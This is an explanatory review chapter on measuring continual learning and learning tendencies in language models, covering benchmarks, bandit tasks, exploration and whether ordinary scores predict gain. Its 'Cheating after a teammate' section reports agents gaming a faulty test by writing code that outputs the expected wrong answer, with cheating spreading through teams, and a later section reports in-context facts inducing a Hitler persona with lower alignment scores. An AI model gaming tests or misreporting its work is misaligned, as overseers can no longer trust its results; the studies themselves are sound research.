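EBR-bench keeps the weights fixed, so it can't show whether changing them would work better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compares eight methods that store experience in different places. Except for part of one experiment, all the tests used Qwen3-8B.

- **Prompt methods:** GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. ACE edits a playbook. Neither changes the weights.
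- **Training on correct answers:** SFT adjusts all the weights to reproduce the answers. SDFT does the same while pulling the model towards its own previous version.
- **Learning from the model's own attempts:** GRPO generates groups of answers and reinforces the better ones. SDPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from the model's previous version.
- **Context compression:** Cartridges trains a small extra component for each stage. In-place TTT adjusts some weights for a single input and then resets them.

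The researchers divided each test into K stages and measured accuracy on every stage after each round of learning. If Rᵢ,ⱼ is the accuracy on stage j after learning from stages 1 to i, and R₀,ⱼ is the accuracy before any learning, then

backward transfer = average of (R_K,ⱼ − Rⱼ,ⱼ) over all stages except the last

forward transfer = average of (Rⱼ₋₁,ⱼ − R₀,ⱼ) over all stages except the first

Suppose a model scores 70% on ferry fares just after learning them and 55% after it also learns freight charges. Its backward transfer is −15 points, so it has forgotten some of the fares. If learning the fares raised its accuracy on freight charges from 30% to 36% before it had seen any freight examples, its forward transfer, which is a form of gain, is 6 points.

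No method did well on every kind of change.

| What changes | Test | Methods that did best | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT and SDPO | GEPA and ACE forgot; compression learned little |
| Some of the facts | Monthly copies of Wikipedia | GRPO | GEPA and ACE learned new facts but lost old ones; SDFT and SDPO also lost old ones |
| A slow trend with much noise | Share prices after annual reports | SDFT, SDPO and Cartridges | GEPA, ACE and GRPO did worse on future years |
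| The results of the agent's own actions | Linked tasks in a copy of Gmail | ACE and SFT, the only two tested | Success fell as the chains got longer |

GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. But it was much worse at replacing outdated facts, and its score on Wikipedia facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harrington and colleagues call this failure catastrophic memorising, because the model keeps old facts that it should revise and becomes less accurate on others in the process.

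GEPA learned the changed facts best, scoring 0.24 on them by the last stage, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The unchanged facts weren't included when it revised its prompt, so there was no penalty for revisions that made those answers worse. A version that also checked old answers might do better. *Harness Continual Learning* uses this approach, accepting a change to the harness only if earlier successes still hold.

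The comparison was uneven because the training methods received the 500 changed facts as questions and answers, while the compression methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, received about 528 whole articles per stage. The compression methods had to extract the facts as well as store them, which may partly explain why they learned so few.

In the share-price test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years increased from near 50% to about 62%. This increase may overstate the learning, because fewer future years remain to test on at each stage. If shares mostly rose in the last of those years, a model that usually predicted a rise would also appear to improve.

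In the Gmail test, each task depended on what the agent had done before. For example, an agent might create a label, rename it and then apply it to an email. A playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training raised Qwen3-8B's from zero to 40.0%, but most of the experience it trained on came from a stronger agent's successful attempts.

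Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt methods alone are insufficient for most kinds of change, but caution that the results might differ for larger models or with reasoning switched on. Prompt methods need a model that can write useful instructions and then follow them, while training needs much less from the model at the start. Testing an 8-billion-weight model with reasoning switched off therefore puts prompt methods at a particular disadvantage. EBR-bench supports this, since learning through notes improved as the models became stronger.

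### Context or weights

Researchers disagree about whether frozen weights limit models. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the labs' current bet and argues against relying on it.

The bet is that training on millions of tasks with checkable results will produce a model that can learn almost anything within a session. This training uses far more examples than a person would need, but the developer spreads the one-time cost over billions of sessions. New employees often take six months to become productive. If a context window could hold six months of experience on the job, a model might learn the work without any change to its weights.

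Some leading researchers think continual learning is a manageable problem. According to Transformer, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says he has evidence that it "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to develop something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. But Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

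With 2026 almost over, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic. A gain of two to five objectives after eight extra playthroughs is real progress from zero, but Epoch AI calls it modest.

Size is one obstacle to keeping everything in context. Agents in EBR-bench compact their records more than once per playthrough, so even at the lower threshold of 250,000 tokens, ten playthroughs produce about 5 million tokens or more. A person would need 20 to 40 hours to play the same games. Roughly a week's work can therefore overflow the windows of 1 to 2 million tokens that Transformer described in January, and six months' work would overflow them many times. Windows may keep growing, but for now an agent on a long job has to rely on summaries and notes.

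Patel adds that a longer context window may not be enough. He cites Amodei's remark that performance can degrade when a model trained on short contexts works with long ones. Patel doubts that skill will carry over from office tasks to building a business if it doesn't fully carry over from short tasks to long ones.

His main argument is that a developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same coding problem, but can't rerun an election or a court case a thousand times. In such fields, a model has to learn from scarce and ambiguous experience. This is a good argument for learning during use, but it doesn't clearly favour changing the weights. Models often need fewer examples to learn from context than from weight updates, as in the mathematics tests by Hu, Lian and colleagues.

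*Continual-ARC* offers some evidence for Patel's view. Training the model's weights with a method called DAgger let it learn to solve new puzzles from a series of only 200, while learning through the harness did not. However, DAgger needs a stronger teacher model whose reasoning is available, and the most capable agents have no such teacher.

Patel also objects that learning only in context is wasteful. He estimates that labs use 30% to 50% of their computing to run models for users, and what the models learn there is lost unless it gets back into the weights. A lesson that stays in one customer's context can't help other customers. Some customers would prefer this, since the most useful lessons may be about how their own business works.

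Updating the weights has drawbacks too. New training can overwrite old knowledge, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. A model that learned from every user would also be easy to corrupt, because people could teach it to behave badly. *HERD* (2026) argues that a harness can't solve continual learning alone, no matter how strong the model is or how long its context. But it proposes updating the weights only for some experiences and leaving the rest to the harness. This hybrid method lowered the model's score on a general test by 6.3 points, while most of the weight-training methods it was compared with lowered the score by 20.0 to 25.5 points.

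HERD starts from the idea that intelligence is a form of compression, and that weights compress experience into something general. Patel similarly says that compression helps people generalise. But a short list of rules also compresses experience, and a model can write one without any training. It is harder to tell which lessons can be put into words. A fact about a database column can be, but a feel for when to fight and when to move in a board game may not be.

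The human brain appears to use both approaches. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually. An AI system could likewise keep recent experience as text and later train the most lasting parts into its weights. Google's Titans design is an early step towards combining the two. A small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen.

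If models start to change after release, it will be even harder to say what a score should be attributed to. Harrington and colleagues started with the same Qwen3-8B each time and ended up with systems that differed greatly in what they had learned and forgotten. Anyone benchmarking such systems would have to name the model, the harness, the updating method and the experience that method used.

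## Tendencies in how a model learns

Gain and learning efficiency measure how well a system learns, but two systems can learn equally well in different ways. A system shows its learning dispositions, such as a tendency to explore, when the prompt doesn't tell it how to learn, whereas its ability to learn is how well it can learn under the instructions that suit it best.

### Two models with the same scores

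Suppose Model A and Model B score the same on every stateless test and learn equally well when the prompt tells them to explore. Without that instruction, only Model A tries new things.

Few-shot and long-document tests can't distinguish these models, because the tester supplies all the evidence. A stateful run can't either if the system is told to explore, or if the useful information turns up anyway during the work. The models would differ only in a stateful run with neutral instructions, where a system has to give something up now to learn something that helps later. Agents tried a low variety of decks in EBR-bench, which is roughly this kind of test.

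Running the same test with and without an instruction about how to learn separates what a model tends to do from what it can do. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) did this with agents that handled 90 turns of scheduling requests. The agents had three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without warning. Ye scored the agents by multiplying together the shares of tool calls that went to the working group after each change, so a perfect score is 1.

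| Model | Score by default | Score when told to reuse what worked and switch after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 and MiMo score similarly by default, but GPT-5.5 can follow the changes when given the instruction, so its low default score doesn't reflect a lack of ability. MiMo's low score does, or at least reflects an inability to follow this instruction.

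GPT-5.5's default was also reasonable. It usually called the working tools together with others, which uses extra calls but completes the task. After a switch to tools that had never worked before, it completed 87% of its turns, compared with 60% for MiMo. A test that recorded only completed tasks would not show that GPT-5.5 was hedging.

### Three trips to Planet X

Many studies of learning tendencies use repeated-choice tasks, also called bandits. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) told models that they were space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, each with an unknown chance of gold. Before every choice, the prompt listed the results of all earlier trips.

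A simple rule describes how a learner might keep track of each planet:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing. The rate, between 0 and 1, determines how far each surprise moves the estimate. Suppose two learners each start with an estimate of 0.5 for both planets and visit X three times.

| Trip to X | Outcome | Estimate with a rate of 0.2 | Estimate with a rate of 0.8 |
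|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gold | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.90 |
| 2 | Gold | 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68 | 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.98 |
| 3 | Nothing | 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.54 | 0.98 − 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.20 |

The slow learner still slightly prefers X, while the fast one now prefers Y, whose estimate is still 0.5. A second formula turns the estimates into choices:

P(choose X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(estimate of X − estimate of Y)))

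The parameter τ sets how strictly the learner follows its estimates. At τ = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high τ it always takes the option with the higher estimate.

Researchers can't observe a model's rate directly, so they infer it from the model's choices. With τ = 5, the slow learner has a 55% chance of visiting X a fourth time, and the fast learner has an 18% chance. Suppose a model chooses X, X, X and then Y. Multiplying the probabilities of those four choices gives 0.10 for the slow learner and 0.33 for the fast one, so the fast rate explains the choices better. If the fourth choice had been X, the products would have been 0.12 and 0.07, which favours the slow rate. Four choices are weak evidence, but with thousands of them, researchers can search for the combination of rate and τ that fits best.

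Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 through 200 series of 100 trips in each condition. When both planets had a 25% chance of gold, people divided their trips about evenly. At the most predictable output setting, the models made at least 80% of their trips to the same planet in 90% to 97% of series, and switched after 3% to 9% of the trips that found nothing. The fitted rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.17 to 0.33 when X had a 75% chance of gold and Y had a 25% chance.

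This rigidity barely lowered the models' scores. If both planets are equally likely to yield gold, every strategy finds it on about 25 trips in 100. If X is better and never changes, sticking with X is nearly ideal, and Gemini found gold on 74 trips, when the best possible average was 75. An ordinary score would therefore not reveal the tendency in either condition. The rigidity would affect the score if the planets swapped their odds of gold halfway through.

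The models' behaviour is clearer than the fitted numbers. Wang and colleagues capped τ at 5, and nearly all the fits reached that cap. With estimates of 0.25 and 0 for the two planets, a learner with τ = 5 would choose the better one only 78% of the time, so it would be much less rigid than the models were. The fitted rates may partly reflect this mismatch. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first.

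A formula can fit a model's choices well without capturing how the model learns. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows that on a task where the better option changes, a formula that simply repeats earlier choices can predict the next choice reasonably well, even though it does not use outcomes. Running the fitted formula through the task by itself is a useful way to check whether it adapts as the model did.

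### Exploring and exploiting

A learner exploits when it takes the option that looks best so far, and explores when it tries another to find out more. Counting how often a model switches options is a crude measure of exploration, because a model that chooses at random also switches a lot.

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, used a better method as part of an early set of seven psychology experiments. A model sees four results from two options and then has either one choice left or six. Exploring is pointless with one choice left, since the model can't use what it finds out. So a tester can measure

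directed exploration = share choosing the less familiar option with six choices left − the same share with one choice left

Choosing at random adds equally to both shares and cancels out.

Most of the models in CogBench beat people on this task while exploring less. In another experiment, a player earns money by pumping up a balloon but loses it all if the balloon bursts. Two versions of LLaMA 2 got the same score, although one always took the risk and the other never did. Those models are long out of date, but the results show why CogBench reports ten measures of behaviour separately from performance.

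Later studies also found little exploration by default. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on an inferior option when the prompt gave only a general goal; a second version of the prompt told them directly to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes the same default and reports that further training improved performance on bandit problems. According to a short review in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models that reason before answering behave more like people on simple bandit problems but still have trouble directing their exploration in complex ones.

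Asking a model whether it is exploring may reveal little about whether it is. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but how strongly they stated this intention did not correlate with how new or unusual their choices were. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, the correlation became positive on all three of the study's measures, so part of the problem may be that the models did not know where to explore.

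In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish varied behaviour from investigation. An agent studying a new material could test many ideas in arbitrary order, or it could predict the result of each experiment and run the one that would best separate its hypotheses. They argue that current agents do the first. They call a system "curious" only if it also keeps what it learns beyond the context window, a requirement that concerns memory more than exploration.

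Agents can also fail to act on what they have already seen. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. In 97.5% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b read that a certain command would display the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased that share from 11% to 37%.

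An agent might leave a file called "solution" alone because using it looks like cheating, so the numbers probably exaggerate the lack of curiosity. But at least some of the missing exploration would have been useful, because a prompt that told agents to explore first also raised scores by an average of 2.6 points on the original benchmarks, which had no planted solutions.

### Speed, direction and order

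One standard for judging whether a model changes its beliefs too slowly or too quickly is Bayes' rule, which gives the size of the change that the evidence justifies. A tester asks for the model's beliefs after every round, plots its changes against the ideal ones and measures the slope. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size, and a lower slope means they are too small. In repeated games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a slope of about 1 for Llama 3.1 70B in early rounds and a lower one later. The later changes were therefore too small even after allowing for the fact that an ideal learner also makes smaller changes as evidence builds up.

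Slow change is consistent with the rigid early beliefs that Asawa and colleagues saw in Continual Learning Bench, but models adapted quickly in other tests. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models typically adjusted faster than people to both positive and negative feedback in a card-sorting task whose hidden rule changes without notice. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes sessions in which a model switched to a different set of answers after a single error. The study selected those sessions partly by how well the model did right after the error, so they don't show how often such switches happen.

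The tasks probably explain much of the contrast. In card sorting, one "incorrect" after a run of correct answers almost proves that the rule has changed, whereas on a planet with a 25% chance of gold, a trip that finds none gives very little information. So a learning rate fitted to one kind of task doesn't measure how fast a model learns in general.

To test for unequal weight on good and bad news, researchers give the update rule two rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one rate when the outcome is better than expected and another when it is worse:

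new estimate = old estimate + rate₊ × surprise, if the surprise is positive

new estimate = old estimate + rate₋ × surprise, if the surprise is negative

CogBench found that almost all its models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) found the reverse in medicine, where evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the models' risk estimates further than matched evidence of improvement. The difference was 4.8 percentage points when the evidence was subtle and 19.7 when it was strong, and it remained after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. It may partly reflect sensible caution, since doctors also take a bad sign more seriously than a good one, but a probability estimate should not depend on how harmful an error would be.

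Overweighting recent events follows from a high rate. Under the update rule, an outcome from k trials ago has a weight of

rate × (1 − rate)ᵏ

With a learning rate of 0.8, the latest outcome counts for 80% of the estimate and the one before it for 16%. If the environment doesn't change, all outcomes should count equally.

A tester can measure this without fitting anything, by giving two fresh copies of a model the same history in opposite orders. In the example, the three trips to X brought gold, gold and nothing. If the empty trip had come first, the slow learner would have ended at 0.62 instead of 0.54, and the fast one at 0.96 instead of 0.20. CogBench found high learning rates in most of the models it tested, but Wang and colleagues found low ones, so not all language models overweight recent events.

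### Too much, too little and enough

The best level of each of these tendencies depends on the task, so they shouldn't be scored like abilities, where more is better. For example, an agent with 40 questions to answer about a database should explore it more than an agent with only one question, but either could explore too much.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, published a formal model in February that allows for this. They start from a standard formula for ability:

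P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is how sharply success depends on the difference, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The curve only ever rises with ability. For a propensity, their word for a systematic tendency, they multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and each task has an ideal band from b_low to b_high. The first curve lowers the chance of success when a system has too little of the tendency, and the second when it has too much. The factor A scales the peak to 1, and the full version also increases a when the band is narrow. For a band from −1 to 1 and a starting value of a = 1, a system at 0 succeeds every time, one at either edge succeeds 57% of the time, and one at 2 or −2 succeeds 7% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, a system can't have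 too much of the tendency, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

One of their examples is a system that is biased towards red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The two tasks are equally easy but have different bands.

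Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. None is a learning disposition, although the formula would suit exploration well. They estimated each model's propensities from multiple-choice questions and tried to predict its successes and failures on other tests. Across six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to ability scores improved predictions on a benchmark the predictor hadn't seen by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was negligible on benchmarks it had seen. The gain is small, but these were exam-style tests, and they expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks.

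### Cheating after a teammate

A model's work may also depend on what it sees others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited tricks to pass a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. To cheat, an agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

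GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights did not change. A benchmark that ran each agent alone would have classed the model as rarely cheating.

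Only part of the jump is due to the teammate. Agents in teams also read a sentence explaining that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading only that sentence. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

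A cheat in the record shows agents both how to cheat and that the system allows it, and both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, so approval made a difference, but most agents still copied. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings or for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

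Cheating also spread without any approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

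Models don't copy everything. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents combined a private clue with what they knew of other people's choices. They overreacted to clues that contradicted their existing belief and underreacted to clues that agreed with it, so they needed a stronger consensus than they should have before they ignored their own clue and followed the crowd. Vaid's agents had a different reason to copy, because honest work couldn't pass and a teammate had found something that did.

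### A persona from harmless facts

Models also differ in how broadly they generalize from what they read. In a LessWrong post about research from early 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues described filling the context with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border." Each fact was harmless, and none named him. After about six of these facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers to questions about its name and family.

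The change extended to unrelated topics. A judge model scored alignment from 0 to 100 on answers to five questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Llama's average fell from about 92 to 53. On a set of 38 questions it fell less, from 91 to 74, because many of them gave the persona little chance to affect the answer. Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B shifted the same way but needed more facts.

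Berczi and colleagues attribute the sudden change to accumulating evidence. If each fact tripled the odds of the Hitler persona and the starting odds were 1 to 729, the persona's probability would be under 4% after three facts, so a tester who stopped there would rarely see it. The probability would rise to 50% after six facts and 99% after ten.

The method also worked with the film character the Terminator and, more weakly, with US presidents. It failed with facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples, although earlier researchers had produced broad changes by training models on those datasets. It probably failed because such facts don't point to any one well-known character. So the model tends to adopt a familiar persona that fits the evidence, but a few facts don't generally cause broad changes in its behavior.

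### Whether the prompt creates the tendency

Some evidence supports the objection that all these tendencies are artefacts of prompting, and that different wording would have produced different ones. GPT-5.5 called all five groups of cloud-storage tools per turn when Ye described them as parts of one service, but about one when Ye described the same tools as competing providers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could raise or lower most models' propensities almost at will with a system prompt.

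But a tendency can respond to instructions and still be a standing one, just as a cautious clerk can take risks when her manager tells her to. What matters is whether differences between models survive changes that shouldn't matter. A tester can repeat a task in many wordings and calculate

stability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between wordings)

If fitted rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 between models and 0.05 between wordings, stability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 80%. If the standard deviation between wordings is 0.2 instead, stability is 20%, and most of the variance in the rates comes from the prompts' wording.

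Smolin and Wilder (2026) show in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that a capable model's beliefs can hold steady when questions are worded differently. They took 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease, and asked models about each case in 16 ways, requesting probabilities, decisions or bets. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred for each case predicted most of the variation in answers to questions they had held back. Weaker models were much less consistent. The study didn't test how a model's beliefs change with experience.

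It is harder to find tendencies that hold across tasks. Models were slow to change in the planets task but quick in card sorting, and they gave more weight to good news in CogBench but to bad news in medicine. It will be hard to tell whether these differences come from the models or the tasks until a study gives the same current models several of these tasks.

Testing a tendency across sessions means starting a fresh copy of the model each time. Wang and colleagues found that fitted rates were highly consistent across their 200 series, but every series used the same prompt. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The habit mostly disappeared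 with the conversation. The disposition is the agents' susceptibility to the habit, since new agents kept picking it up whenever Vaid showed them an accepted cheat.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that whether a language model has goals depends largely on whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation, and finds the evidence inconclusive. A tester doesn't need to settle whether a model has goals, because predicting its behaviour requires only that the behaviour be consistent. Even a tendency that appears with just one prompt matters to people who use that prompt, and it is ordinary for a harness to include a sentence explaining how a system accepts work.

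## Whether ordinary scores can stand in for measures of learning

Measuring gain takes a lot of extra testing, but nearly every major model already has ordinary benchmark scores. If those scores predicted gain well, hardly anyone would need the extra tests.

### The argument against ordinary scores

The case for measuring learning separately has four steps:

1. Ordinary benchmark batteries reset the system between tasks.
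2. So learning across tasks cannot affect the score.
3. How well a system performs at the start does not fix how well it learns.
4. So the scores do not measure learning across tasks.

According to Asawa, testers treat a model as "amnesic" so that its results on different tasks are independent, which lets them combine the results into one number. When plotted in task order, such results scatter around an average, while the results of a model that learns should rise.

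In Asawa's hypothetical example of the third step, a strong system whose performance stays level earns a higher total than a weaker one that improves with experience.

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to show that the scores don't measure learning across tasks. Step 3 bears on whether the scores can stand in for such a measure, but it is too weak to show that they can't. Starting ability could predict learning ability without determining it, just as a child's height at ten predicts her adult height fairly well.

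### Where one task ends

The first step is true of most benchmark batteries, and of all nine benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's benchmarking suite is an exception because it now includes EBR-bench, Epoch's repeated board game.

The second step follows from the first, but its importance depends on what the tester counts as one task. If a ferry clerk prices 40 tickets and forgets everything after each one, learning can't affect the total score. It can if the tester presents the same 40 tickets as one long task, because the clerk can use what they learned from the early tickets to price the later ones.

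Final scores on long agent tasks can also mix learning with prior knowledge. In a 12-hour run on the gravitational-wave task in *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.5's best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent first turned a vague brief into an analysis that the judge could score. When direct repairs stopped helping, it split the mismatch between its signal and the real one into three smaller problems and worked on those. A battery that recorded only the final 67.0 could not separate whatever the agent learned during the run from what it already knew about signal processing.

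So ordinary scores increasingly reflect some learning within a task as well as starting skill. They still leave out learning across tasks, because the agent that finished with 67.0 would begin its next task without that experience. Learning within a task may predict learning across tasks, since both require a system to draw lessons from feedback. But learning across tasks also depends on what the system keeps when a task ends, which can't be tested if the system is reset between tasks.

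### Whether a better start means better learning

Several results suggest that ordinary scores cannot stand in for measures of learning. In *EvaLearn*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had similar accuracy on independent attempts, but experience helped one and hurt the other. On the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain, models near the top rank differently by total reward than by gain. When EBR-bench launched, newer models started with higher scores than older ones but improved no more with practice.

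Still, knowledge often helps people learn, and the same may be true of models. A bookkeeper who understands tax will probably learn a new set of tax codes faster. The theory behind *EdgeBench* makes a similar assumption. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share of the achievable score that an agent has reached by time t, then

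dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The table shows what happens to three imaginary agents with β = 1 if each works for four times as long as it has so far.

| Score now | Score after four times as long | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 21 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |

All three agents follow the same learning rule, but the one with the middle starting score gains the most. A higher starting score could therefore go with larger gains among weak models and smaller gains among strong ones. Even if the theory is wrong about how agents make progress, any test with a maximum score will limit the gains of systems that start near that maximum.

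### Benchmark scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general factor, g, explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that in psychology, general intelligence refers to these correlations and not simply to how many abilities someone has. Krakauer applies the idea to 39 language models and 14 benchmarks, treating the models as the test-takers.

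Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on a set of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

Principal component analysis measures how far one number can replace many. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum captured about half the variation and gave similar, positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but weak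 at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models.

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found a single general factor and one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

If the ability to learn depends on the general factor, a general index should predict it. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in either world.

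If the deep view is right, almost any improvement in a model would also make it a better learner. But if the contingent view is right, models would become better learners only if developers worked on that ability, and the correlation could disappear if they stopped. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

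### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks into one measure of general capability. It uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's formula, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from benchmark scores alone, without using the models' release dates or compute. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

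Two benchmarks can be equally difficult and still separate models differently. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score increases from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the method to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress. The index has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it combines, but some correlation is inevitable because Epoch AI calculates the index from their scores.

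Epoch AI also plots models' EBR-bench scores against the ECI, with a line showing the score expected at each ECI value. A model above the line plays Earthborne Rangers better than expected from its general capability.

The plotted score combines how well the model would have played anyway with what it gained from practice, so a model that was unusually good at card games from the start could be well above the line without having learned anything. The learning scores would be more informative, but Epoch AI now analyses them internally and no longer publishes them as charts.

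### Predicting a final score without predicting gain

A system's score after practice is its starting score plus its gain. Suppose a battery measures starting scores perfectly, and gain has no relationship with them. The battery will still correlate with the final scores, because they include the starting scores. If s_B is the standard deviation of the starting scores and s_G is that of the gains, the correlation is

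r = s_B / √(s_B² + s_G²)

If the standard deviation is 15 points for starting scores and 5 points for gains, the correlation between the battery and final scores is 0.95. The battery would then explain 90% of the variation in final scores but none of the variation in gains. A close fit between the ECI and EBR-bench scores would therefore not show that the ECI predicts learning.

A tester should correlate the battery with gain itself, using separate stateless runs for the starting score and the baseline. If the same run is used for both, a lucky result raises the starting score and lowers the measured gain, so models with high starting scores appear to learn less than they do.

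### Eight models and the best three

Even if ordinary scores correlate strongly with gain, they may be little help in choosing between the best models. The table shows made-up results for eight models released over four years.

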